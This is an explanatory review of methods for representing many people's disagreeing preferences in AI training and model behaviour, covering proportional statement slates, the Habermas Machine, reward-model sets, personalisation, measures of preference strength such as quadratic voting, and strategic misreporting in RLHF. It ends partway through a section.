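In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to explain their views on abortion in their own words and to rate five example statements. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict ratings and write statements. When they hid one of a participant's ratings, the model's prediction of it was off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering program for that and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

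Three of the five statements on the slate were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four of them said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

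For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the original responses and asked it for five representative statements. That slate also did well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". Much of the success therefore probably came from the language model and the familiarity of opinions about abortion, rather than from the selection procedure. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members for their slate and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. The researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated, so some unwritten statement might still have broken it.

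They suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and the organisers would reject the slate if the votes on any participant's statement revealed a neglected group. This check would use people's real votes rather than the model's predictions.

Creating a slate for a whole country is also difficult because the language model cannot read millions of opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no practical procedure can keep the guarantee if the model reads only an eighth of the participants' opinions at a time. But the proof relies on contrived opinions, in which almost any small set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure, a random sample is enough, and its size need not grow with the population.

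### What happens when the model makes mistakes?

Boehmer and colleagues extended the method to allow for errors and replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. A statement now needs support in proportion to its length, so one that takes up a fifth of the words needs the support of a fifth of the participants.

They calculate how much each kind of error weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one point in either direction. Under the weakened guarantee, a group whose members all rate some statement at 6 can end up with statements they rate at 4. If the model finds statements with only half the support that the best ones would have, a group must be twice as large to be sure of representation, for example 40 people instead of 20. The researchers also prove that no other procedure could do better against errors in the ratings.

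Their program, PROSE, needs only ordinary text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. To look for neglected groups, they tried many other statements and counted how often one broke the guarantee. With PROSE, 5% to 19% of statements did, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o read everything and wrote the slate in one step.

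But no reviewer or resident rated these slates. GPT-4o predicted the ratings used in the evaluation, using different, more expensive prompts than PROSE did. The two sets of predictions correlated fairly weakly, although both were meant to estimate the same people's opinions. The abortion pilot is better evidence that people feel represented, though it covered only one topic.

### The Habermas Machine

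*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to write one statement that a whole group could endorse. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, built it from two copies of Chinchilla, an old language model, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

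Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether the UK should privatise the National Health Service. One model drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. Participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

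The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. They gave one member of each group some training and offered a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. In later experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases, and a separate test showed that the criticisms themselves improved the statements. The mediators were not professionals and couldn't revise their statements, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the system would do against an experienced mediator.

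To measure the influence of minority opinions, the researchers used a program to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. On a scale where the majority's average opinion is 0 and the minority's is 1, the first group statements were at 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of 29%. After the criticisms, the statements moved to 0.36. This suggests that criticism gave minority members somewhat more influence over the text than their numbers alone would. However, a statement's position on the line does not show whether it included the minority's reasons. Outside readers judged whether the statements included the minority view and found no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators'.

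Participants' own opinions moved the other way, more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups also became more united, and in one set of experiments the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise when people only read each other's opinions, so the group statements probably contributed to the increase. The experiments cannot show whether minority members changed their minds because of better arguments or because they saw that they were outnumbered.

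The system's voting rule, the Schulze method, does not protect minorities, because it always elects a majority winner if there is one. If the drafts were the three answers in the example, it would pick A. The system can find a compromise only if one of its drafts appeals to enough of the majority. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that a different voting rule could give minorities more weight. They also warn that the system may predict some people's rankings less accurately, especially those of people who write in non-standard English. The votes counted for those people would then be less likely to match their actual preferences.

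The paper also discusses larger groups, where aiming for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and then combine the statements in stages. People could check each stage, but the views of a thinly spread minority might be lost. If one person at every table held the same view, all 100 statements could omit it, and a view held by 100 people would be missing from the later stages.

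Other critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus, so a system that searches for it may undermine the kind of discussion he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in 2024, noting that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants cannot talk to each other. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although a machine can summarise thousands of opinions, people still have to read, write and come back for the next round.

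These objections matter less if a developer only wants help with drafting. For example, a system like this could draft a principle about when the common good should come before individual liberty, a question Anthropic's public constitution left open. Participants could then vote on the draft, and their real votes would matter more than the model's predictions.

### A small set of reward models

Statements describe opinions, but a developer also needs something to train the model on. One option is to train several reward models that together reflect the population's disagreements. In a *pairwise-calibrated* set, the share of reward models that score answer x above answer y matches the share of people who prefer x. Five reward models could match the three-answer example exactly if three ranked the answers A, C, B and two ranked them B, C, A.

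A set can match the percentages without containing the right groups, because different populations can produce the same 60 to 40 splits. A calibrated set could include two models that rank C first, even though nobody in the example does.

*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version of the problem in which everyone has ranked all the answers. The task is to replace n people's rankings with k rankings that still represent them. For every whole number t up to k, if at least t × n/k of the original rankings share a feature, at least t of the new ones must have it. The paper considers three kinds of feature.

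| Requirement | Feature to preserve |
|---|---|
| Positional proportionality | An answer is among the top ℓ places, for any ℓ |
| Pairwise proportionality | One answer ranks above another |
| Proportionality for solid coalitions | A set of answers fills the top places, in any order |

In the three-answer example, a set of five rankings has each one stand for 20 people, and three copies of the majority's ranking plus two of the minority's meet all three requirements. With only two rankings, each stands for 50 people. Two copies of the majority's ranking would then also meet all three requirements, because the minority has only 40 members. The minority is guaranteed a ranking only when the set has at least three.

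Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that the first and third requirements can each always be satisfied, and they give fast methods for finding suitable rankings. They also prove that, for any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, some collections of rankings have no solution that satisfies pairwise proportionality.

Their smallest case has four people, two new rankings and 24 answers. Both new rankings must keep any preference that all four people share, and at least one must keep any preference that two of them share. The researchers arrange the answers in four loops of six. Around each loop, preferences shared by everyone alternate with preferences shared by only two people. No ranking can keep every preference in a loop, because it would have to place an answer above itself. If one new ranking kept none of a loop's two-person preferences, the other would have to keep them all, so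 each must keep at least one from every loop. But further unanimous preferences connect the four loops in a ring, and a ranking that keeps a two-person preference from each loop would also have to place an answer above itself, so no two rankings can meet both requirements.

Such cases may be rare. A computer search covering four people, two new rankings and up to seven answers found no failures. The researchers also prove that pairwise proportionality is always possible when preferences have either of two common structures. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the answers can be placed in a line, such as from left-wing to right-wing, so that everyone likes answers less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The three-answer example has this structure, with C between A and B. When preferences are single-peaked, one set of rankings can meet all three requirements. Preferences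 are *single-crossing* if the people can be placed in a line so that, for any two answers, everyone who prefers one is on the same side of everyone who prefers the other. The developer can then meet the pairwise and coalition requirements using participants' own rankings.

Opinions on a single political issue may roughly fit one of these patterns, but a chatbot's answers also vary in length, tone and caution. Relaxing the pairwise requirement may not be a good solution, because if a preference needs twice as many supporters to earn each place, a developer can always satisfy the requirement with copies of any ranking and its exact reverse, without asking anyone's opinion. The results are also theoretical. Most participants compare only a few answers, and nobody has yet shown how to turn these representative rankings into working reward models with the same guarantees.

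A developer with a representative set of reward models would still have to decide how to use it. If the five models voted on each answer, A would always win, because three of them represent the majority. Picking one model at random would bring back the lottery, and letting users choose among five trained models would move towards personalisation.

### Should models learn personal preferences instead?

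Gârbacea argues that developers should train models to adapt to each user instead of combining preferences into one standard for everyone. The model's prompt could include a description of the user's preferences, or a developer could train a small add-on for each user. She reports that one system can run thousands of these add-ons on a single graphics processor, and she cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. These gains are reasonable evidence for adapting style and format, but much weaker evidence about moral or political disagreements.

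In the three-answer example, perfect personalisation would give the sixty A, which they value at 0.7, and the forty B, which they value at 0.9. None of the combining rules in the previous section gives either group more, because with perfect personalisation nobody has to accept an answer meant for someone else.

In practice, the model has to infer what each user wants. If it guesses a user's group correctly with probability q and otherwise gives the other group's answer, the expected value is 0.1 + 0.6q for a majority member and 0.9q for a minority member. Giving everyone C yields 0.6 for a majority member and 0.7 for a minority member. Personalisation is therefore better for the majority only if the model guesses correctly more than 83% of the time, and for the minority only above 78%. The model may have no information about a new user on which to base a guess.

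A personalised model therefore still needs a shared default. If the default is A, every new minority user starts with an answer they value at 0 and has to teach the model otherwise. C would be a safer default, but choosing it is a collective decision that affects everyone who never changes the settings. Gârbacea wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what the model has learned about them. That would help people who know about the controls and have time to use them.

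A more serious difficulty is that the values in the example count only the person who receives the answer and leave out anyone else it affects. If a user asks for a cruel message about a colleague, satisfying that user's preferences does nothing for the colleague. Gârbacea accepts this and distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Models can freely adapt their style, tone, length and level of expertise to the user. They need safeguards when they adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm must be the same for everyone.

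The distinction is useful, but many of the hardest cases fall between its two categories. If the sixty always read A and the forty always read B, neither group sees the other's argument, and over time this may affect how they vote or treat each other. Gârbacea recognises the danger of such filter bubbles and suggests requiring personalised models to show people a range of views. For some questions, that would mean returning to something like C, even for users who prefer A or B.

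She also responds to the worry that a detailed profile would help a model manipulate its user. She argues that giving everyone the majority's preferences is a form of manipulation too, because it makes people more alike. This is the weakest part of her case. A shared standard can be unfair, but outsiders can inspect it, whereas they may never see an argument tailored to one person's fears. Her proposals for independent audits and for tests designed to provoke harmful adaptations are a better response.

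Limits that bind all users cannot be personalised. If 60 people want a model to refuse requests for realistic fake videos of politicians and 40 want it to comply, letting each user choose would satisfy the 40 but do almost nothing for the 60, who object to other people making the videos. Gârbacea proposes setting such limits through open deliberation and procedures for challenging the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. Personalisation would leave fewer decisions for those procedures, but many of the most contested would remain.

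## How can strength of feeling be counted?

When a decision about a model applies to every user, the developer may want to know how much people care as well as what they prefer. In the three-answer example, a developer who knew everyone's true values could average them.

| Answer | Total from the sixty | Total from the forty | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 0.7 = 42 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 0.42 |
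| B | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 0.42 |
| C | 60 × 0.6 = 36 | 40 × 0.7 = 28 | 0.64 |

C wins easily, although sixty of the 100 participants prefer A, because each of the sixty loses only 0.1 by getting C instead of A, while each of the other forty gains 0.7. But averaging does not protect a group just because it is a minority. If the forty had valued A at 0.6 instead of 0, A would have won with an average of 0.66, even though it would still have been their last choice.

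### What comparisons leave out

Developers rarely have numbers that measure strength of feeling. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a rival that has slightly better style on two others. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, though most people would prefer the model that corrects the error. They prove that no training method using only comparisons can always find the preferred model. Their theorem concerns one developer weighing different prompts against each other, but comparisons also leave out strength of preference when a developer weighs different people.

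The percentage of people who choose an answer is a poor substitute for how strongly they feel. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake or without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry formula would treat correcting the spelling and removing the advice as equally large improvements.

Comparisons can still carry some information about intensity, because people choose less consistently when two answers seem about equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between two answers' scores replaced by β times the gap between the values that person gives them. This β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, and is unrelated to the training penalty that earlier sections called β. When β is 5, a person chooses an ideal answer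 over a worthless one 99% of the time, but chooses an answer they value 0.1 more only 62% of the time. As β grows, people choose more consistently, until their choices show only which answer they prefer. The earlier sections assumed that people always choose the answer they value more.

Hesitation changes the winner in the three-answer example.

| Comparison | No hesitation | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
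| A chosen over C | 60% | 39% |
| A chosen over B | 60% | 58% |
| C chosen over B | 60% | 66% |

When β is 5, the sixty often pick C over A because they barely prefer A, while the forty pick C over A 97% of the time. C now beats both alternatives, so RLHF and Nash learning would both choose it. Once β rises above about 17, both methods choose A again.

### How much average benefit can a method lose?

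Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of missing information by a method's *distortion*. For a given population, they calculate

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average benefit}}{\text{average benefit the method achieves}},$$

and a method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible. In the three-answer example without hesitation, RLHF and Nash learning achieve 0.42 when 0.64 was possible, a ratio of about 1.5.

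If each person supplies one comparison, every method has some distortion, however many people take part. Suppose β is 5 and there are many candidate answers. Twenty people value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0. The other eighty value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The twenty almost always choose the special answer, but the eighty choose against it only 62% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly.

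The comparisons therefore contain almost no clue as to which answer is special, and a method can do little better than choose at random. It will usually pick an answer with an average value of 0.08, when the special answer would have given 0.20. That ratio is 2.5. If the eighty's preferences become weaker still, and the groups' sizes change so that every pair still splits evenly, the ratio approaches the general bound

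$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. Several comparisons from each person might reveal the special answer, because the same twenty people would keep choosing it. But RLHF and Nash learning pool the comparisons and ignore this pattern, so the bound still applies to them.

| Method, with β = 5 and no training penalty | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least 2.53 |
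| Nash learning | 2.53 |
| RLHF | Between about 3.5 and 6.4 |

Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on distortion, and keeps it even when the policy has to stay close to the starting policy. Under that constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Gölz and colleagues show how this happens with three answers, X, Y and Z. Z appears in most of the comparisons, but the starting policy hardly ever gives it. A large majority likes Z best and slightly prefers X to Y, while a tiny minority loves Y. The reward model scores X and Y mainly by how often each beats Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does because of its few devoted supporters, so it gets a higher score. Training cannot move the policy far enough to give Z, so it shifts the policy to Y, which almost nobody wants.

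These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how often real populations come close to them. Gölz and colleagues consider Nash learning's guarantee quite reasonable. If people choose a worthless answer over an ideal one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is about 2.34.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups. The forty, for example, get nothing from Nash learning when nobody hesitates.

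### Repeated choices and response times

A developer could learn more by asking each person to make the same comparison several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that current practice is far from this. A January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from unnamed models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

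The natural estimate of how much more someone values x than y is the logarithm of x's wins divided by its losses, all divided by β. This becomes infinite when the person chooses the same answer every time. Capping the estimate at the largest possible gap creates a bias, because the cap removes errors in one direction and leaves those in the other. Aiyer and Shao instead use

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H_{\text{wins}}-H_{\text{losses}}\right),\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,\quad H_0=0.$$

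Suppose β is 5 and everyone compares A with C ten times. Each majority member chooses A six times, so the formula estimates that they value A 0.07 more than C. Each minority member always chooses C, so the formula estimates that they value A 0.59 less than C. The average over all 100 people is −0.19, which is close to the true −0.22 and correctly puts C ahead.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the answers' average values are. If the gap between them halves, the capped method needs about four times as many repetitions, but this method needs only a fixed number more. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. However, their proof treats each repetition as an independent choice. A person asked ten times whether A is better than C will probably remember their first answer, and repeating it would make them look far more certain than they are.

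Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time people take to choose, so they need only one choice from each person. They borrow a model from psychology in which evidence for the two answers builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. When the preference is strong, the evidence reaches the threshold sooner, so a quick choice suggests strong feeling. They derive a weight for each response time so that averaging the weighted choices of many anonymous people gives the true average preference.

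Their method did better than using choices alone on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between payments at different times. They did not test it on people comparing a chatbot's answers, and standard datasets of such comparisons do not record response times. Long answers take longer to read, so a developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If the forty were more careful than the sixty, they would take longer to decide and seem to care less than they do.

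### Asking people for a number

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five raters how much they would pay, out of a fixed total budget, to replace one answer with another. The raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and said it took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted other amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Five raters are enough to show that the format is workable, but too few to show whether it would represent a varied population. The raters also never had to pay, so the amounts may differ from what they would really have given up.

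OpenAI collected ratings from far more people in its 2025 survey, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published them. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria that an answer might meet, such as presenting arguments on both sides, and rated each one from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the model should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants also wrote criteria of their own, which nobody else saw or rated. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

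They released the data in two forms. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including those that contradict each other. To score an answer, a program adds up a contribution from each criterion j that the answer meets:

$$\bar w_j\, n_j^{1/4},$$

where w̄ is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. The program then divides the total by the highest achievable score.

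The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10 × 1. If 16 people rate a criterion at 5 on average, it contributes 5 × 2, which is also 10. One person with a strong opinion therefore counts for as much as 16 people with moderate ones. If the program added up the ratings instead, the 16 would outweigh the one by 80 to 10.

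Opposing ratings cancel each other out. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it adds nothing to the score, just as if none of them cared. The published data would still show the conflict.

CoVal-core is a shorter version with up to four criteria for each prompt. Language models and human reviewers reworded the criteria as positive instructions, merged those that overlapped, and kept the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets, so a developer using CoVal-core does not see how strongly people felt about each one.

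Hitzig and colleagues say that the core set often reflects dominant views. One of their examples is a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context, and another is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core set contains neither, and its first criterion is to use a neutral, culturally sensitive tone.

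To test the scores, the researchers showed 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey, answers to 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the one that the original participants had liked best, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

| Measure | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
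| Individuals prefer the higher-scoring answer | A little over 60% | A little over 60% |
| Score agrees with the crowd's average ranking of a pair | 75% | 76% |

People agreed with the scores more often when the gap between two answers' scores was larger. This is decent evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, including people who had no part in writing them. But both measures reward a score for predicting common preferences, so the discarded criteria may still have mattered to the people who wrote them, even though the core set did as well as the full set. The test also used rankings, so it could not show whether someone who rated a criterion 10 cared twice as much as someone who rated it 5.

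### Quadratic voting

People can exaggerate their ratings because giving one issue a 10 doesn't limit how they rate the others. *Quadratic voting* makes them choose what matters most by giving each participant a budget of credits to spend on votes. Casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

Suppose each of the 100 participants has 50 credits to spend across two decisions. The first is whether the model should give A or C, where the strength of preference is 0.1 for each of the sixty and 0.7 for each of the forty. The second is between answers D and E to another prompt, where the sixty prefer D by 0.7 and the forty prefer E by 0.1.

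| Decision | Each majority member | Each minority member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 1 vote for A (1 credit) | 7 votes for C (49 credits) | C wins by 280 to 60 |
| D or E | 7 votes for D (49 credits) | 1 vote for E (1 credit) | D wins by 420 to 40 |

Under ordinary majority voting, the sixty would win both decisions. With quadratic voting, each group wins the one it cares about more.

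Because each extra vote on an issue uses more credits than the last, it makes sense for participants to vote in proportion to how strongly they feel. The first vote takes 1 credit, the second another 3 and the seventh another 13, so a person who keeps adding votes on one issue soon reaches the point where the credits would be more useful on the other. If every vote took one credit, each participant would do best to spend all 50 on the issue they cared about most, and the votes would not show how much they cared about the other one.

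This argument assumes that people think an extra vote is equally likely to change the result, whoever casts it. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that this is false once everyone votes strategically. But it also proves that, in a version where people pay for their votes, the process becomes efficient as the number of voters grows, meaning that it tends to choose the option with the greatest total value.

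The proof does not carry over directly to surveys with free credits. People who pay for votes can keep their money if they don't care about an issue, but free credits have no other use, so people may spend them all on issues that barely matter to them. A person with two accounts could also get the same number of votes for fewer credits than a person with one.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned Americans to give their views on public issues using an ordinary agree–disagree scale, the same scale with an added question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. They then checked which answers best identified people who cared enough to act on their opinions. Both alternatives did better than the ordinary scale, and quadratic voting improved on it most consistently. A developer who finds quadratic voting too complicated could start with the added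 question.

*Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* (2025), by the research group Crowd Dynamics Lab, reports that people's quadratic votes in surveys matched their donations more closely than ordinary ratings did, though quadratic voting takes more mental effort. An earlier summary by the lab (2022) reports that medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. In preliminary results, neither a budget with a flat price per vote nor a quadratic price without a budget was better than ordinary ratings, so the advantage apparently depends on combining a budget with a quadratic price.

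People may still prefer a simpler format. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a survey in which respondents tried ranking options and dividing a fixed number of votes among them, then scored how well each method let them express their preferences. Dividing votes scored 7.63 out of 10 and ranking scored 6.06. These scores reflect how well respondents felt they could express their preferences, whereas the Crowd Dynamics Lab tested only how accurately people expressed them.

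None of these experiments involved a chatbot's answers. Quadratic voting needs a list of issues that people can weigh against each other, so it suits a choice among principles better than thousands of separate comparisons. Anthropic's public constitution, with its 75 equally weighted principles, would have been a good place to try it.

### Does one person's 8 mean the same as another's?

All these methods assume that one person's feelings can be compared with another's. The assumption is easy to see with ratings, since one participant may give an 8 to anything pleasant while another may save it for matters of conscience. It is less obvious with repeated choices, which are comparable only if everyone has the same β, or with response times, which are comparable only if everyone has the same threshold.

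Refusing to compare one person's satisfaction with another's also has a disadvantage. Echenique and colleagues cite 1977 work by d'Aspremont and Gevers that traced Arrow's impossibility theorem to the assumption that such comparisons cannot be made. If some comparison is possible, a developer can choose the answer with the highest average value without breaking any rule of consistency.

An exact comparison is often unnecessary. In the three-answer example, suppose the minority's numbers must all be multiplied by some factor to put them on the same scale as the majority's. C still has the highest average for any factor between about 0.21 and 3.75. But A and B tie at 0.42, so if C were not available, the slightest difference in how the groups use the scale would decide the winner. A developer can therefore check how far the scales would have to differ to change a result, and trust only results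 that only a large difference would change.

Another remedy is to put everyone's ratings on a common scale. If a developer stretches each person's ratings so that their least favourite answer gets 0 and their favourite gets 1, the averages become 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.81 for C. C wins again, but A now beats B clearly. The gap between A and B was 0.6 for the sixty people and 0.9 for the forty, but stretching makes both gaps 1, so the result between A and B depends only on how many people prefer each. With only two answers, stretching always turns the average into a majority vote and discards information about how strongly people feel.

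Adjusting ratings across many prompts at once is better. Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each rater names by how much those amounts usually vary. Someone who names large sums for everything then has no more influence than someone who names small ones, but both can still show that they care more about one prompt than another. Quadratic voting has a similar effect because it gives everyone the same budget.

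These adjustments do not show whether one person feels more strongly than another. A participant who cares by 0.7 about one issue and 0.1 about another would cast the same seven votes and one vote as someone who cares by 0.07 and 0.01. A blind user who depends on the model every day may care more about nearly everything it does than someone who occasionally uses it to check trivia, but both get 50 credits. Equal budgets are easier to defend as a rule of fairness, because everyone gets the same total influence and decides where to use it. That seems a better basis for a public process than claiming to measure anyone's feelings. A developer who wants to give more weight to people with more at stake should state that openly and decide it separately.

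### Feelings about other people's conduct

Counting intensity is most controversial when people have strong feelings about what others do. Suppose ten of 100 participants would like help with a speech for a same-sex wedding, and each values a warm, helpful answer 1 point above a refusal. Fifty others will never ask for such a speech, but each prefers a refusal by 0.25 points. The objections add up to 12.5 points and the benefits to 10, so averaging would make the model refuse, even though the objections are mild and come from people the answer doesn't affect, while the benefit to those it does affect is large.

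A developer who counted only people's preferences about the answers they receive themselves would exclude too much. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. The women he might turn away are not part of the conversation, so the ratings of people who object on their behalf are one of the few ways their interests can influence the answer.

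It seems reasonable to count concern about harm to others but not disapproval alone. Fake videos of politicians deceive voters, for example, but someone who objects to a stranger's wedding usually cannot point to a comparable victim. However, people who disapprove of something often believe that it does harm, and we cannot tell from a rating of −10 whether the participant fears for someone's safety or finds the subject distasteful. In another CoVal prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core criteria, the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some would see this as protecting a child who may be gay, and others as strangers overruling a family's religion.

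Equal budgets reduce the problem only a little. Credits that people spend on strangers' weddings are no longer available for matters that affect them, but people with few concerns of their own have plenty to spare. A developer would do better to ask participants who they think an answer would harm, and to investigate those claims separately before averaging ratings. If an answer really would harm someone, the case for limiting it does not depend on how many people feel strongly about it.

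## What can participants gain by misstating their preferences?

In the three-answer example, averaging everyone's ratings selected C, assuming all 100 participants reported their values honestly. If the forty instead rate B at 1 and both other answers at 0, the totals become 42 for A, 46 for B and 36 for C. B wins, and each of the forty gets an answer they value at 0.9 instead of 0.7. If the sixty then also exaggerate, rating A at 1 and the others at 0, the totals are 60 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C, so A wins, as it would in an ordinary majority vote.

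The table shows the winner in each case, with its true value to a majority member and then to a minority member.

| | Forty honest | Forty exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty honest | C (0.6, 0.7) | B (0.1, 0.9) |
| Sixty exaggerate | A (0.7, 0) | A (0.7, 0) |

The sixty majority members gain by exaggerating, whatever the forty minority members do. A then wins, because even the minority's highest possible ratings give another answer only 40 points. When both sides exaggerate, the result is therefore the same as under majority rule, and the compromise is not chosen. Each minority member loses 0.7, while each majority member gains 0.1.

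Participants can make their favourite answer win by rating the compromise as worthless, without lying about which answer they like best or planning it together. If everyone else is honest, 25 of the sixty are enough to make A win, and 28 of the forty are enough for B. Some of them might give that rating only because they always use the ends of a scale.

Misstating a preference can also help a compromise win. RLHF without a training penalty behaves like a Borda count, which gives A 120 points, C 100 and B 80 when everyone is honest. If the forty pretend to like C best, C's total rises to 140 and it wins. The sixty could prevent this by pretending to like C least, which makes A win again. Each group's best ballot depends on how it expects the other to vote. If the sixty pretend to like C least but the forty answer honestly, B wins with 140 points, and the sixty get their least favourite answer.

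### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misstating a preference, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule meets this standard. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states that if a rule uses ranked ballots to select a single option without using chance, at least one of the following is true: somebody could gain by lying in some situation, one voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or the rule can produce no more than two outcomes.

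The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. It guarantees only that there is at least one possible set of ballots on which one person would gain by lying, not that such ballots are common or that the person would recognise the opportunity. Switching from rankings to ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because a broader theorem by Gibbard covers every kind of ballot.

Gibbard's 1977 paper also covers rules that use the ballots to set each option's probability of being chosen. He assumes that voters rank all the options without ties and judge a lottery by its average value to them. A strategyproof rule must then be a random mixture of rules that each count only one person's ballot and rules that each restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options.

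Random dictatorship is such a mixture. Another mixture draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the three-answer example, this second rule chooses A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. The average value per participant is 0.49, compared with 0.42 under random dictatorship and 0.64 if everyone got C. With ten answers, though, any given answer would be in the draw only one time in five, so the rule would often choose an answer that everyone likes less than some other answer.

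Gibbard proves that, with three or more options, ruling out such results leaves only mixtures of dictatorships. If a rule must also never produce a lottery that everyone would swap for a different one, the only rule left is a single fixed dictator. Random dictatorship fails this test in the example because everyone prefers C to the lottery. Gibbard calls the permitted mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for communities to make decisions.

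### What one dishonest participant can do to training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to model training. Each of k participants receives a fixed list of n pairs of answers and chooses between the answers in each pair according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Participants value an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and each has their own weights. A dishonest participant makes every choice as if they had a different set of weights. The developer wants to maximise the average benefit, while the dishonest participant cares only about their own benefit from the final policy.

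One of their examples has two participants and two features, say detail and warmth. The first participant cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both participants are honest, the balanced answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first participant pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced answer's total falls to 0.5 and the detailed one wins. The lie raises that participant's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

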